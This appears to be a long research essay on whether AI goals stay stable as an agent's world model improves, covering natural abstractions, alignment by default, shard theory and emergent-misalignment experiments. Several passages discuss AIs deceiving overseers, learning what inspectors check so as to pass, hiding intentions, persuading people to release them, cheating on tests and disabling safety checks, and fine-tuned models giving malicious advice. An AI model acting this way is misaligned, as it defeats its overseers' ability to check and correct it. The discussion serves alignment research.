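If stating a goal in natural concepts makes it last, bad goals should last as well as good ones, because whether a concept survives refinement doesn't depend on whether it is good to want it. This is the neutrality argument. For example, an AI that wanted to cover the Earth in diamond would keep that goal however much its understanding of physics improved, for the same reasons that an AI that wanted to cure disease would keep its goal.

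### Opposite goals in the same concepts

Wentworth and Lorell give necessary and sufficient conditions for a guaranteed translation, and the conditions involve only observations and latent variables. The agent then applies its old utility function U to the translated state, and U can be any function. If the translation preserves the goal of an agent that wants as many healthy people as possible, it also preserves the goal of an agent that wants as few as possible, with exactly the same error, because the second agent's utility function is −U.

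In an online discussion of the natural abstraction hypothesis, one commenter illustrated this with two chess players, who may see the board in the same terms, such as material advantage and king safety, and still want opposite results. Their goals are literally U and −U, since whatever is good for one player is equally bad for the other. After ten more years of study, both would understand king safety better, but each would still be trying to win.

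Others have made similar points. One commenter compared the hypothesis to a menu, since it might settle which norms are available but not which to choose. Another imagined explaining human happiness to an alien until both agreed on exactly what the word refers to, and finding that the alien still didn't care whether people were happy. *Simulators Increase the Likelihood of Alignment by Default*, a post written after the release of GPT-4, considers an AI in which a reasoner consults a separate world model. Such a reasoner could take its values from any natural abstraction, and "trees" is at least as natural as "human values".

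These statements mostly concern which goals an AI might acquire. The theorem implies that they extend to which goals it would keep, but Wentworth and Lorell state their conditions without mentioning goals and leave this implicit. Arbital's account of the orthogonality thesis, which claims that the possible designs include both AIs that make paperclips and AIs that are nice, also leaves it implicit. *What is the natural abstractions hypothesis* comes close to stating it with the example of a mind that cares mainly about building great cars. That mind still has a reason to learn how materials change under high pressure, because this affects its cars. If minds with very different aims have reasons to learn the same concepts, minds with terrible aims do too.

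Refining a world model also affects beliefs and goals differently. An AI with false beliefs about chemistry will make bad predictions, which give it a reason to correct those beliefs, but an AI with a bad goal can predict as well as any other. A critic replied that developers choose what to reward, so training can penalize bad behaviour as reliably as false predictions. That is true if training covers the situations that matter, but it affects only which goal the agent starts with. It gives no reason to expect a bad goal to be corrected once the agent is improving its own world model.

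The neutrality argument would fail if discovering what is good were enough to make an agent want it. One essay argues that if there are objective moral truths, a mind vastly more intelligent than any human would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would change its goals to match. The essay treats the objections as serious enough to give the orthogonality thesis only about a 50% chance of being true. The argument is weakest in assuming that a mind that sees what is good will pursue it. A paperclip maximizer could agree that pleasure is objectively good and have no more interest in producing it than the alien had in human happiness.

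### Whether some subjects get more protection

A goal U and its opposite −U are equally protected because both use the same concepts. This doesn't settle whether goals about different subjects are equally protected too. The simplest position is that they are, provided their concepts are natural. An agent's goals of having diamonds, a certain temperature or a large human population would then be equally protected. The theorem supports this position to the extent that its error bound depends only on how well a concept meets the theorem's conditions, and not on what the concept is about. But concepts meet those conditions to different degrees, so in practice some goals may be better protected than others.

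Simple physical goals may be more likely than human values to survive changes in an agent's world model. If human values are as reflective as Yudkowsky believes, and that makes them unnatural, an agent could keep its concepts of diamond and temperature through many refinements of its model while its concept of human welfare shifted. One commenter expects the natural abstraction hypothesis to hold for most concepts but not for morality, because he thinks there are infinitely many valid moralities and nothing in the environment narrows them down.

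Complexity gives another reason. In the coin example, the theorem guaranteed that an agent with a refined model would misjudge its goal at most 6% of the time. Suppose a goal depends on ten concepts, each with that guarantee, and a mistake about any one of them is enough to make the agent misjudge the goal. The guarantee for the whole goal is then only that the agent will misjudge it at most 60% of the time. The true rate could be far lower, but the upper limit rises with every concept the goal uses. A mistake about a single concept can also be disastrous. The post on simulators gives the example of an AI that has almost exactly human values but defines "person" wrongly, and so fills the universe with unconscious robots that act happy.

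However, some of what makes human values seem unnatural doesn't stop them from surviving a change in an agent's world model. Suppose they amount to a particular balance between health, friendship, freedom and other natural things, and that this balance is an accident of evolution and history that no other mind would arrive at independently. Once an agent has the balance written down as a function of those things, it only needs to recognize them in its new model to compute the same function. The theorem then covers the goal however arbitrary the balance is. The arbitrariness still makes it hard to give an agent human values, but it is much less of an obstacle to the agent keeping them.

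This doesn't help an agent whose goal is "whatever people value" and which has to work out again what that is in each new world model. That agent needs the concept of human values itself to survive.

### Alignment by default

Human values may also get more protection than diamonds, because people are part of what an AI's model has to predict. The main source for this idea is Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020), which asks whether ordinary machine learning could produce an aligned AI without special effort. Wentworth put the chance at about 10%.

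Wentworth begins with a model that simulates every molecule in a group of people. The model contains their values, but nobody could use it to give an AI those values without knowing which patterns of molecules to look for. In *The Pointers Problem*, he similarly argues that the conceptual difficulty is in the "pointers", not the "values".

Trees raise the same difficulty in principle, since a simulation of a forest doesn't label the trees. Yet networks that learn only to predict often have a simple representation of trees, such as a single neuron or a single direction in activation space. Wentworth argues that this happens because "tree" is a natural abstraction and no real system has the capacity to track molecules instead.

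Wentworth suggests that values are part of a natural summary of humans in roughly the way that branching patterns are part of a natural summary of trees. Many people object that human values can't be natural because evolution assembled them haphazardly, but he answers that evolution assembled trees haphazardly too. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would end up with a simple representation of human values.

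Developers would then train the system on data about what people want. Such data always reflects people's values imperfectly, and a system that fitted it perfectly would learn its flaws. Wentworth hopes the data will be too noisy for that, so that the easiest way for the system to do well is to use the representation of human values it already has. The data would have to indicate human values well enough while still being too noisy to reveal the details of how people collected it, and Wentworth admits that there may be no such data. He gave this step a 10–20% chance if the first succeeded. Multiplying that by his estimate for the first step gives 7–14%, in line with his overall figure.

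One critic pointed out that a system able to represent human values could probably also represent what people say about their values, and that the latter concept will better predict training data made up of human feedback. A reviewer used learning theory to argue for Wentworth's approach, saying that a system that has already learned from plentiful observations needs fewer labelled examples to learn what people want. This is true, but the prior learning makes other goals just as easy to learn. If a system has a million equally accessible concepts, 20 well-chosen yes-or-no examples are enough to single one out, because 20 halvings reduce a million to about one. The examples could single out "what people say they value" just as quickly, and no number of them will separate the two concepts if both agree on every example.

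### What people care about and human values themselves

Wentworth later said that almost everyone he had talked to about the post had missed the distinction between human values and the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people. He was confident that those things are natural abstractions, and he raised his estimate for this to at least 85%. He was much less confident about human values themselves, mainly because they vary so much between cultures. The misreading is understandable, since the 70% estimate in the post is for a simple representation of "human values".

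One reply suggested that cultural variation might count in favour of the hypothesis. People disagree about why liberty matters and how much of it to trade for other things, but they can disagree about this only because they share the concept. This supports Wentworth's distinction, since the concept of liberty may be natural even if no particular way of weighting it against other values is.

If "person" is a natural concept, an AI that wants to help people can keep its goal as its world model changes, but so can an AI that wants to keep every person in a cage, since "cage" is probably natural too. Wentworth's 85% estimate is therefore evidence that good and bad goals are equally protected. Only the less certain claim, that human values are themselves natural, would give goals about those values an advantage over goals about diamonds. Even if that claim is true, good agents would have no advantage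 over malicious ones, because an agent that wants to frustrate human values also needs to know what they are.

The need to predict people may also be temporary. An AI has a reason to model people in detail while their choices affect its plans, but it would lose that reason if it became so powerful that nothing people did could help or hinder it. An AI that wanted diamonds could then let its understanding of people decay, though one that already wanted to satisfy human values would still need the concept of human values to pursue its goal.

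*Simulators Increase the Likelihood of Alignment by Default* gives a different reason why human values might have an advantage. It treats a language model as a simulator of the many characters in its training text. Further training selects one of these characters, such as a helpful assistant, and most of the thinking happens inside the simulation. The text contains many characters who act on human values and almost none who want as many trees as possible, so the selected character is more likely to have human values. The paper puts the chance of alignment by default at about 30%.

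This is a reason to expect better goals at the start, but it doesn't make them more stable afterwards. It is also weaker than it looks, because human text is full of people who want power, revenge or praise. The post concedes that if the underlying network became an agent in its own right, there would be no reason to expect its values to resemble human ones. It suggests testing the main claim by giving an untuned model a story about a character with several possible goals, and counting how often the model's continuation has the character pursue each one.

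### Five goals compared

The table applies these considerations to five goals. The classifications are judgments, and some entries in the last two rows are open to dispute.

| Goal | Can an observer recognize it from separate parts of the world? | Is the concept reflective? | Does predicting people require it? | Would it be good for a powerful agent to pursue it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds | Yes | No | Hardly | No |
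| Paperclips | Yes | Slightly | Hardly | No |
| Human happiness | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Only in part |
| Human approval | Yes | Slightly | Yes | No |
| Human values | Their inputs, yes; the balance among them, perhaps not | Heavily, according to Yudkowsky | Yes, at least roughly | Yes |

A goal about diamonds is well protected against changes in an AI's world model, except in edge cases such as diamonds made of carbon-14. A goal about paperclips is slightly less protected, because whether a piece of bent wire counts as a paperclip depends partly on what people could use it for. But an AI can learn the relevant facts about human hands and paper like any others.

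Happiness usually shows in a person's face, voice and behaviour, but these signs can disagree. A deeper model of the brain might also divide happiness into several states, with no obvious way to weigh them against each other. An agent that cared only about happiness might sacrifice other things people value, such as honesty or control over their own lives.

Human approval is the most worrying example. People express approval in ratings, words and purchases, and anyone who wants to predict people's behavior has to understand it. It is also close to what developers measure when they train an AI on human feedback, so an AI is more likely to acquire this goal than one about diamonds. An agent that wanted approval for its own sake might get it by deceiving people. "What people would approve of after careful reflection" is a much better goal, but it is harder to observe.

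Which position is right matters more for human values than for the other four goals. If natural inputs are enough, human values are about as safe as diamonds once an agent has them as a goal. If the agent needs the concept of human values itself, they may be the least safe of the five. The need to predict people gives human values an advantage, but it gives approval the same one.

### When stability helps

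Whether stable goals are good news depends on how likely the agent's first goal is to be good, compared with whatever would replace it. The following model is an original illustration and does not come from the literature. Let g be the chance that the first goal is good, s the chance that it survives refinement, and a the chance that a goal is good after drifting. The chance that the agent ends up with a good goal is

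sg + (1 − s)a

This equals a + s(g − a), so greater stability helps only if g is larger than a. If training produces good goals 30% of the time (g = 0.3) and drift produces them 5% of the time (a = 0.05), raising s from 0.2 to 0.9 increases the chance of a good end from 0.10 to 0.275. If instead g is 0.05 and a is 0.3, the same increase in s lowers the chance from 0.25 to 0.075.

Good and bad goals may also differ in how well they survive. If human values are fragile and diamonds are not, for example, good goals might survive 20% of the time and bad ones 90%. The first case then gives

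0.3 × 0.2 + (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) × 0.05 ≈ 0.076

The first term covers good goals that survive. The second covers all the goals that drift, whether they started out good or bad, and 5% of these end up good. The results for different combinations are:

| Good goals survive | Bad goals survive | Good end if g = 0.3, a = 0.05 | Good end if g = 0.05, a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.25 |
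| 90% | 90% | 0.275 | 0.075 |
| 20% | 90% | 0.076 | 0.051 |
| 90% | 20% | 0.30 | 0.27 |

When drift rarely leads anywhere good, protecting bad goals does little extra harm. In the first case, if good goals survive 90% of the time, making bad goals equally durable lowers the chance of ending with a good goal only from 0.30 to 0.275, because most of the bad goals would otherwise have drifted to other bad goals. Whether good goals survive matters about eight times as much. The neutrality argument is therefore a serious objection to stability only if drift has a reasonable chance of improving a bad goal.

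*Orthogonality is expensive*, an online post with discussion, contains an argument that a good goal is unlikely to survive increases in an AI's capability. If each increase shifts the goal slightly, and the goals compatible with human survival occupy a very narrow region of an enormous space of possible goals, almost any shift will move the goal outside that region. The main exception is that human values may occupy a large, fuzzy region, in which case a good goal could shift slightly and still be good enough.

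People who believe in objective moral truth would set *a* much higher, since they expect intelligent agents to discover what is good and pursue it. Drift could also end well if human flourishing is nearly as simple a concept as power, as Ngo suggests it may be. If goals under selection tend towards the pursuit of intelligence, as lumpenspace argues, *a* is probably low.

The estimates of 10% and 30% for alignment by default are at best a rough guide to g, because they cover more than the agent's first goal. They do show how much stability can achieve, though. The chance of a good outcome is a weighted average of g and a, so it can never exceed the larger of the two. If training produces a good goal 10% of the time and drift is no more likely to lead to one, the chance of a bad outcome is still 90% even with perfect stability.

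Wentworth guessed that the long-term chance of alignment by default was about 5%, perhaps half the short-term chance. In the model, that corresponds to an s of about one half if drift almost never leads to a good goal. But he was thinking mainly of AIs that design their successors, so his estimate includes mistakes in building the next AI, which an agent that only improves its own world model would not make.

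The model treats every goal as either good or bad and assumes that goals drift at most once. It also gives every drifted goal the same chance of being good, although one that started close to human values would probably have a better chance than one that started as a goal about paperclips.

### Reading and setting goals while they can still change

Optimists can reply that shared concepts also raise g. If an AI thinks in terms that people understand, developers are more likely to discover its goal and change it before it becomes fixed. Stability would then be an advantage, because a check on the AI's goal today would still be informative after its world model improved.

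Wentworth and Lorell say agents could communicate this way by looking for parts of the world where natural latents exist and using words for those latents. This guarantees that a translation exists, but the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which parts. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth argues that if most human concepts have a reasonably short translation into an AI's ontology, several approaches to alignment become possible again. These include giving the AI human values, getting it to follow instructions as people mean them, and reading its thoughts reliably.

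*Convergence of abstractions* suggests taking a world model that represents human values accurately and building a fairly simple optimizer around it, with that representation as its target. It calls this "far from a sufficient plan" for building safe superintelligence, but a possible stage in a more gradual programme. *Alignment By Default* also considers searching a trained network for its representation of human values. Wentworth thought this was plausible but worried that researchers might not recognize the representation even if they found it, because nobody knows what kind of object to look for.

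Developers could also reward an AI during training for thinking in ways that people can follow. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, a little of this training might be enough. If it is false, the AI may learn to produce neat explanations that earn the reward but have little to do with how it really works.

The survival model gives a rough idea of the possible benefit. Suppose developers can detect half of all bad goals, never reject a good one, and train the AI again after each rejection. The chance that the first goal they accept is good rises from 0.3 to 0.46. If 90% of goals survive and 5% of drifted goals are good, the chance that the AI ends up with a good goal rises from 0.275 to 0.42.

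Finding a concept in an AI doesn't by itself let anyone make the AI want it. One commenter observed that his neighbour would be very happy to get $10,000 from him but can't make him want to give it. Developers can change an AI's parameters, but they may not know which changes would produce the goal they intend. Another commenter imagined four aliens who all understand the same human concept. The first would act on it as soon as someone asked, but the others would need rewards and punishments, brain surgery, and thousands of years of selective breeding, respectively.

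### Shared concepts and deception

Understanding human concepts also helps an AI deceive people, as the commenter who compared chess players also argued. Suppose training rewards some bad behaviour when people miss it and punishes it when they notice. The AI may learn that people dislike the behaviour without coming to dislike it itself. A good model of human values would then help it predict what people will object to and when they are likely to notice.

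An AI with alien concepts might be worse at persuading people. In the discussion of Wentworth's disagreement with Yudkowsky, one participant asked whether an AI with no concept of "easy to understand" would be any good at persuading someone to release it, since its arguments might be too complicated for a human to follow. Wentworth argued that an AI with alien concepts would still have a reason to hide its long-term intentions, because it would realize that its goals were bound to diverge from human ones.

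Natural concepts may therefore make deception either more or less likely. One argument for more likely is that an AI can't pretend to share its developers' goal until it understands that goal, and a natural goal is easier to understand. The counterargument is that a natural goal is also easier to instil through training, and an AI that has the intended goal from the beginning has nothing to hide. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the AI understands what its developers want before it settles on goals of its own. If it does, it may simply adopt theirs, but if it has already settled on different goals, the same understanding helps it conceal them.

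Some optimists think deception of this kind is very unlikely. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, David Wheaton assumes that developers will train AI on human feedback across many kinds of task, and that they will aim for a model that follows directions within ethical limits that don't depend only on consequences. His estimate applies less clearly to an agent that learns mainly from automatic scores on long tasks, where the reward may depend entirely on results.

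In his 2020 post, Wentworth thought the most likely failure was that people would try many training methods and keep the systems that seemed to work. This selects for systems that look aligned, whether or not any of them intends to mislead anyone. He saw nothing in alignment by default that would detect the problem.

Such selection could cancel the benefit of inspection or reverse it. In the earlier calculation, all the good goals and half of the bad ones passed the check. Suppose instead that 95% of AIs with bad goals pass, because they have learned what inspectors look for, while only 80% of those with good goals do, because they answer awkward questions frankly. Passing the check then lowers the chance that a goal is good from 0.3 to about 0.27. Interviews and tests of behaviour are most vulnerable to this, because an AI can adapt to the people judging it. Checks on a network's internal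 workings are harder for it to anticipate, as long as developers don't also train the network to pass them.

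## What goals in trained models attach to

An agent can have an excellent concept of diamond and still care only about glitter. A concept that survives every change in the agent's world model keeps a goal stable only if training attached the goal to that concept. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training would do this.

### Training a robot to want diamonds

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner describes how training might produce an AI that makes a great many diamonds. He chose diamonds to avoid the complexity of human values. In his story the AI kills everyone, but he still counts the training as a success because the AI goes on to make the diamonds. He isn't trying to build an agent that wants only to maximize diamonds, which he thinks would be extremely hard.

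A large network first learns to predict images and text, and forms concepts in the process. It then learns to control a robot by imitating people in simulations, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. Next, the trainers reward the robot whenever it gets near a diamond, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever in the network led to the rewarded actions. The tasks become harder, from crossing a room to winning at chess and solving mazes, with a diamond at the end of each. Throughout training, the network keeps learning to predict its observations, which improves its world model.

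The robot might learn to approach anything shiny. To prevent this, Turner would swap the diamond for a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object, and penalize the robot for approaching. Trainers could also look inside the network and choose scenes in which its concept of diamond is the only one that distinguishes rewarded approaches from penalized ones. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, the network already has that concept, and a small change to its parameters is enough to produce the rule "if a diamond is near, approach it". Turner calls this kind of learned influence a shard. An agent has many shards, and different situations activate different ones.

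Turner expects the diamond shard to keep using the same concept as the world model improves. While training continues, acting on that concept keeps producing reward, so a newer and stranger concept would add little. Once the agent understands its own training, he relies on goal-content integrity instead. The argument from reward also applies to an agent too simple to protect its own goals.

Turner also thinks the agent doesn't need a definition of diamond. Its rule responds more strongly the more clearly an object is a diamond, so the agent steers towards typical ones. Such an agent could make ordinary diamonds for a long time without deciding whether a lattice of carbon-14 counts as a diamond.

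One of his open questions concerns a change of ontology, where the agent may start out believing that it is a robot with a body, then discover that it is a program running across a server farm. "Near" is a relation between the diamond and the agent, and a program spread over many machines isn't near anything in the old sense. A goal about being near diamonds can therefore fail even if the agent's concept of diamond is stable.

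### What else the reward might attach to

Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, answered Turner in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*. He argued that a robot trained only to fetch diamonds never learns to think well, and that tasks hard enough to teach thinking will also reward other inner goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. He expected even the diamond-related part to split into separate goals about glittering things, stones with a certain cut, and closeness to diamonds. When the agent reflected on these goals, the outcome would depend heavily on how it resolved the conflicts between them. For example, someone who greatly enjoys mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it may decide to stop, even though the enjoyment is the stronger feeling.

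Turner agreed that the agent would also have other goals, and that the diamond shard might not form properly. But he asked why a goal about glitter should replace the goal about diamonds rather than exist alongside it. He argued that if the diamond shard is strong when the agent settles its final goals, the agent will reject any settlement that produces no diamonds.

That is convincing only if the diamond shard influences the settlement. Another commenter thought reflection would favour the shards closest to the agent's planning, such as an urge to do science or to gain power. The planner would then work around the remaining shards as quirks. The commenter feels an urge to eat ice cream on sight, for example, but doesn't regard it as a moral value.

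A reader of Turner's post also doubted that what a network learns first has such a lasting advantage. Gradient descent, the standard training method, strengthens every part of the network that would have contributed to the right result, including parts that had no role in earlier successes. Larger networks also change less with each update, so the order in which they learn things may matter less. If so, a newer concept that predicts the reward as well as "diamond" does could gain strength alongside it. The reader was very uncertain about these points.

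The best-known reason to expect a learned goal to diverge outside training comes from human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people later invented contraception. In the discussion of Soares's post, one participant objected that most people in rich countries still have children. Another replied that people tend to have fewer children as education and income rise, and that a population below replacement level shrinks towards zero over generations.

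People's ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could attach their desires only to things they could perceive, such as sex, food and babies. Those desires have lasted through enormous changes in what people believe about the world. Evolution is therefore good evidence that learned goals can miss what selection favours, but it gives little reason to think that goals detach from the concepts they were first attached to. Unlike those ancestors, Turner's robot has the right concept before the rewards begin.

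### From bad code to bad character

The closest experiments involve harmful behaviour in language models. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models, giving them a short round of extra training on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The models began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers named emergent misalignment.

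According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the examples used secure code or presented insecure code as educational material. The educational examples are an important control because they taught the models to write flawed code without implying that the writer meant harm.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment by fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice in one of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. Their test had 44 questions, and they counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical. Wrong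 advice in every field produced misalignment, while correct advice in the same fields did not.

The effect was just as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. So the erosion of safety training, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* emphasizes, can't be the whole explanation.

Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information than a written example of bad advice. They concluded that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the network already represents it.

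To find that representation, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features. They trained it on the model's activity on ordinary pretraining text, the documents a language model first learns from. Then they compared each feature's activity before and after fine-tuning. Of the 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 whose activity had risen, added each one to the model's activity, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

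The most powerful of the ten features normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. Its activity rose noticeably when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though the model's answers still scored zero for misalignment.

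Their explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including villains. The fine-tuning rewards bad advice, and amplifying a villain makes such advice more likely. The model then also gives the other answers such a character would give.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Adding a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models. They then searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected to the features, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. "Villain" may therefore be a natural concept for anything that learns from human writing. As with the similarity between networks' representations, this doesn't show that a mind that learned from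 other data would form it.

### Why models learn the general disposition

A model trained to give bad medical advice could learn to do only that or learn to be harmful in general. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared these two solutions in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. (This is Edward Turner, not the Turner who wrote the diamond story.) Experts who made predictions beforehand had not foreseen the broader solution, called emergent misalignment, so the team wanted to know why networks tend to learn it.

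In earlier work from 2025, Soligo and colleagues subtracted a model's average internal activity during aligned answers from its average activity during misaligned ones. The difference is a direction in the space of possible activity. Adding it to an aligned model made the model misaligned, and removing it from many differently trained misaligned models made them more aligned. Training on different kinds of bad advice had evidently produced much the same internal change.

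An earlier account of the comparison, *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, describes how difficult it was to train a model that gives bad advice only about medicine. Mixing in good advice from other fields didn't work. When bad medical advice made up a sixth of the data, the model still became generally misaligned. Reducing that share enough to prevent this also meant that the model hardly learned to give bad medical advice.

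The team succeeded by adding a training penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the fine-tuned model's answers outside medicine and the original model's. De Blanc used the same measure to compare his corridors.

| Training | Bad answers to medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 examples of bad medical advice | About 60% | About 40% |
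| Bad medical advice diluted 1:12 with good advice in other fields | Under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice, with a penalty for changes elsewhere | Up to 65% | 0% |

The narrow solution is therefore possible, but the general one fitted the training examples better with a smaller change to the network, even though the examples were all medical. It also withstood noise better. To add noise, the team replaced the learned change x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is random noise at right angles to x. If y is as large as x and ε is 0.6, the result is 0.8 of the original change plus 0.6 of the noise, with the same overall size as x. The narrow solution's fit to the training data deteriorated faster at every noise level.

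Finally, the team took models that had learned the narrow solution, removed the penalty, and kept training them on the same medical examples. The models became generally misaligned.

Surprisingly, a generally harmful model fits medical examples better than one that specializes in them. A team member suggested that the narrow model needs an internal check for whether a question is medical, and that this check sometimes fails. The training loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. As an invented example, suppose a narrow model gives the expected bad answer a probability of 0.9 in 95% of cases, but only 0.01 in the 5% where its check fails. Its loss, the mean negative logarithm of those probabilities, is 0.33. A general model that always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.75 has a lower loss, 0.29, even though its average probability is also lower.

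One commenter asked in reply why the check would ever fail, since language models are very good at recognizing medical questions. The objection is fair, and the team had not yet measured whether such failures occur. Another commenter thought the result less surprising because GPT-4o had written the bad advice in response to a two-sentence instruction to be subtly misaligned. Such an instruction may be easier to absorb than a conditional rule.

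Using artificial data could matter a lot. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mistakes people made naturally, they saw less than 1% misalignment as long as the model stayed coherent. Models that learned to cheat on programming tests also scored zero on the main test of misalignment, but they became more likely to deceive users about their abilities and to disable safety checks.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support for the idea that the general solution reflects what a network has already learned. A model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning predicted how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. The researchers also tried different learning schedules to look for solutions that fitted the narrow data equally well but caused less general harm, and found no strong examples.

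### What this suggests about lasting goals

These experiments suggest that a goal's breadth affects how easily a network learns it. "Be harmful" seems to be a simpler goal for a language model than "give harmful advice about medicine and behave well otherwise", because the model already has a compact representation of harmful characters. If goals stated in general concepts are also harder to remove, some misaligned dispositions could be very durable, as we would expect from the neutrality argument.

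The models that lost their narrow restriction also changed in a way that resembles Ngo's account of how values simplify. A specific disposition became one case of a broader one, although the examples stayed the same. If something similar happens as a world model deepens, a goal with many exceptions would be at risk and might end up as a simple goal of causing harm.

However, those models changed while the team was still training them on bad medical advice. The general solution fitted that advice better, so training pushed the models towards that solution. An agent that learns more physics without further training on its goals would not be pushed in the same way.

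A harmful goal that survives many random changes to a network won't necessarily survive other kinds of change, and could easily be removed by training on a few good examples. Random changes rarely point in any useful direction, whereas training that rewards good behaviour pushes directly against the harmful disposition.

It is also doubtful that these dispositions are goals. A model that recommends robbing a bank isn't necessarily trying to achieve anything, and most of the test questions ask only for opinions or advice. The toxic persona feature produces answers in the style of a comically evil character, which is different from planning across many situations to reach one outcome, as Turner's robot would.

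### How easily retraining reverses the change

In the OpenAI experiments, the harmful disposition was easy to remove. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that 6,000 examples of insecure code had made misaligned and fine-tuned it on secure code. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), reports that 120 examples, a fiftieth of the number that caused the misalignment, were enough to reduce it to zero. The same amount of training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, left only 0.5% of answers misaligned.

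Training on unrelated material changed the general disposition more easily than the original habit, which is the opposite of what one would expect if general concepts simply made goals hard to change. The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the model retrained on secure code. Some misbehaviour on a broader set of tests also remained above its original level after 180 training steps.

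One explanation is that good character is an equally general concept. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), Tom Dupré la Tour looked for the features whose activity fell most during training on bad advice. The feature with the largest drop is most active at the marker that opens each assistant reply. Restoring its activity reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model, and fewer than 1% of the answers were incoherent.

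Suppressing the assistant features, whose activation fell, made the original model misaligned only to a limited extent, whereas steering villain features can either cause or reduce misalignment. Dupré la Tour therefore describes the assistant features as protective. The strongest one probably does not represent goodness, though. It responds to instructional web pages, and increasing it makes answers clear, neutral and practical. A goal tied to that concept would be to sound like a helpful manual, which could include explaining how to do harm.

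Some of the evidence for easy reversal has since weakened. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on alternating rounds of good and bad financial advice. At first they found that 40 good examples greatly reduced misalignment, and the recovery looked extremely durable because the model stayed aligned even when they trained it on bad advice again.

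Then they noticed that the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and further bad advice could misalign the recovered model again. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but concluded that both the damage and the repair are very sensitive to superficial features of the data. Their result comes mainly from one model and one topic, and they didn't repeat OpenAI's experiment with secure code. Still, it shows that researchers need to control for answer length before claiming how firmly a disposition is fixed.

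*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the measured size of emergent misalignment shifts substantially when different judges or thresholds score the same answers. It also points out that a standard score doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability, which may lead a model to give bad advice without any change of character. The paper therefore compares each harmful data set with a similar harmless one and measures the model's capability, coherence and refusals separately. It treats the cause of emergent misalignment as an open question.

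### Fine-tuning is not refinement

None of these experiments gives a model a goal and then improves its world model. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples changes what the model tends to do but barely changes its knowledge of physics, people and code. This is why Wang and colleagues expected the representations to remain similar, and it helps explain why features they had found in the original model still worked after fine-tuning.

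In one version of the comparison between narrow and general solutions, the only change is a single vector added to the model's activations at one layer. This can make the model more villainous but is very unlikely to teach it a new science. These experiments show which existing concepts a goal tends to attach to, but not what happens when those concepts change.

In Turner's story, the robot's world model changes because the robot keeps learning to predict while it receives rewards. But the rewards could reattach the goal to the diamond concept after every change. So even if the robot still wants diamonds at the end, we can't tell whether its goal would have survived those changes without the rewards.

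### An experiment that would separate the positions

A direct test would start with a model that knows an older theory but not its successor. Researchers would give it a goal, with enough contrasting examples to show which concept the goal depends on. Then they would teach it the newer theory by further pretraining, without rewarding or mentioning the goal. Removing every trace of a modern theory from web text would be very hard, so it might be better to use a small model in an artificial world whose deeper laws the researchers can reveal later.

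The experiment would need a second copy of the model, with the same goal, given an equal amount of further pretraining on familiar material. Rao and colleagues cite evidence that models tend to drift back towards their pretraining behaviour when training continues, which would weaken a goal whether or not the model learned a new theory. Suppose the model chooses diamonds 80% of the time at the start. If the copy trained on familiar text then chooses them 60% of the time, and the copy that learned the new physics 55%, only the five-point difference between the copies would be evidence that the change of theory disturbed the goal.

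The researchers would also have to confirm that the model had adopted the new theory, by testing whether the model correctly predicts things that the old theory gets wrong. If the model had only memorized some new sentences, goals would look more stable than they are.

Researchers could then test separately for each way a goal might survive. They could look inside the model for the old concept to see whether it is still available, and have the model classify borderline cases to see whether the concept still refers to the same things. To learn whether the model still has diamonds as a goal, they would have to offer it choices in which getting diamonds means giving up something else.

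The main positions predict different results:

| Position | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Natural concepts carry goals through | The new theory causes little extra change in a goal about diamonds, but more in a goal about something the two theories predict differently |
| Deeper models pull goals away | The new theory causes extra change in many goals, and different starting goals lead to different results |
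| Values simplify over time | Groups of narrow goals merge into broader ones, while a single clear goal changes little |
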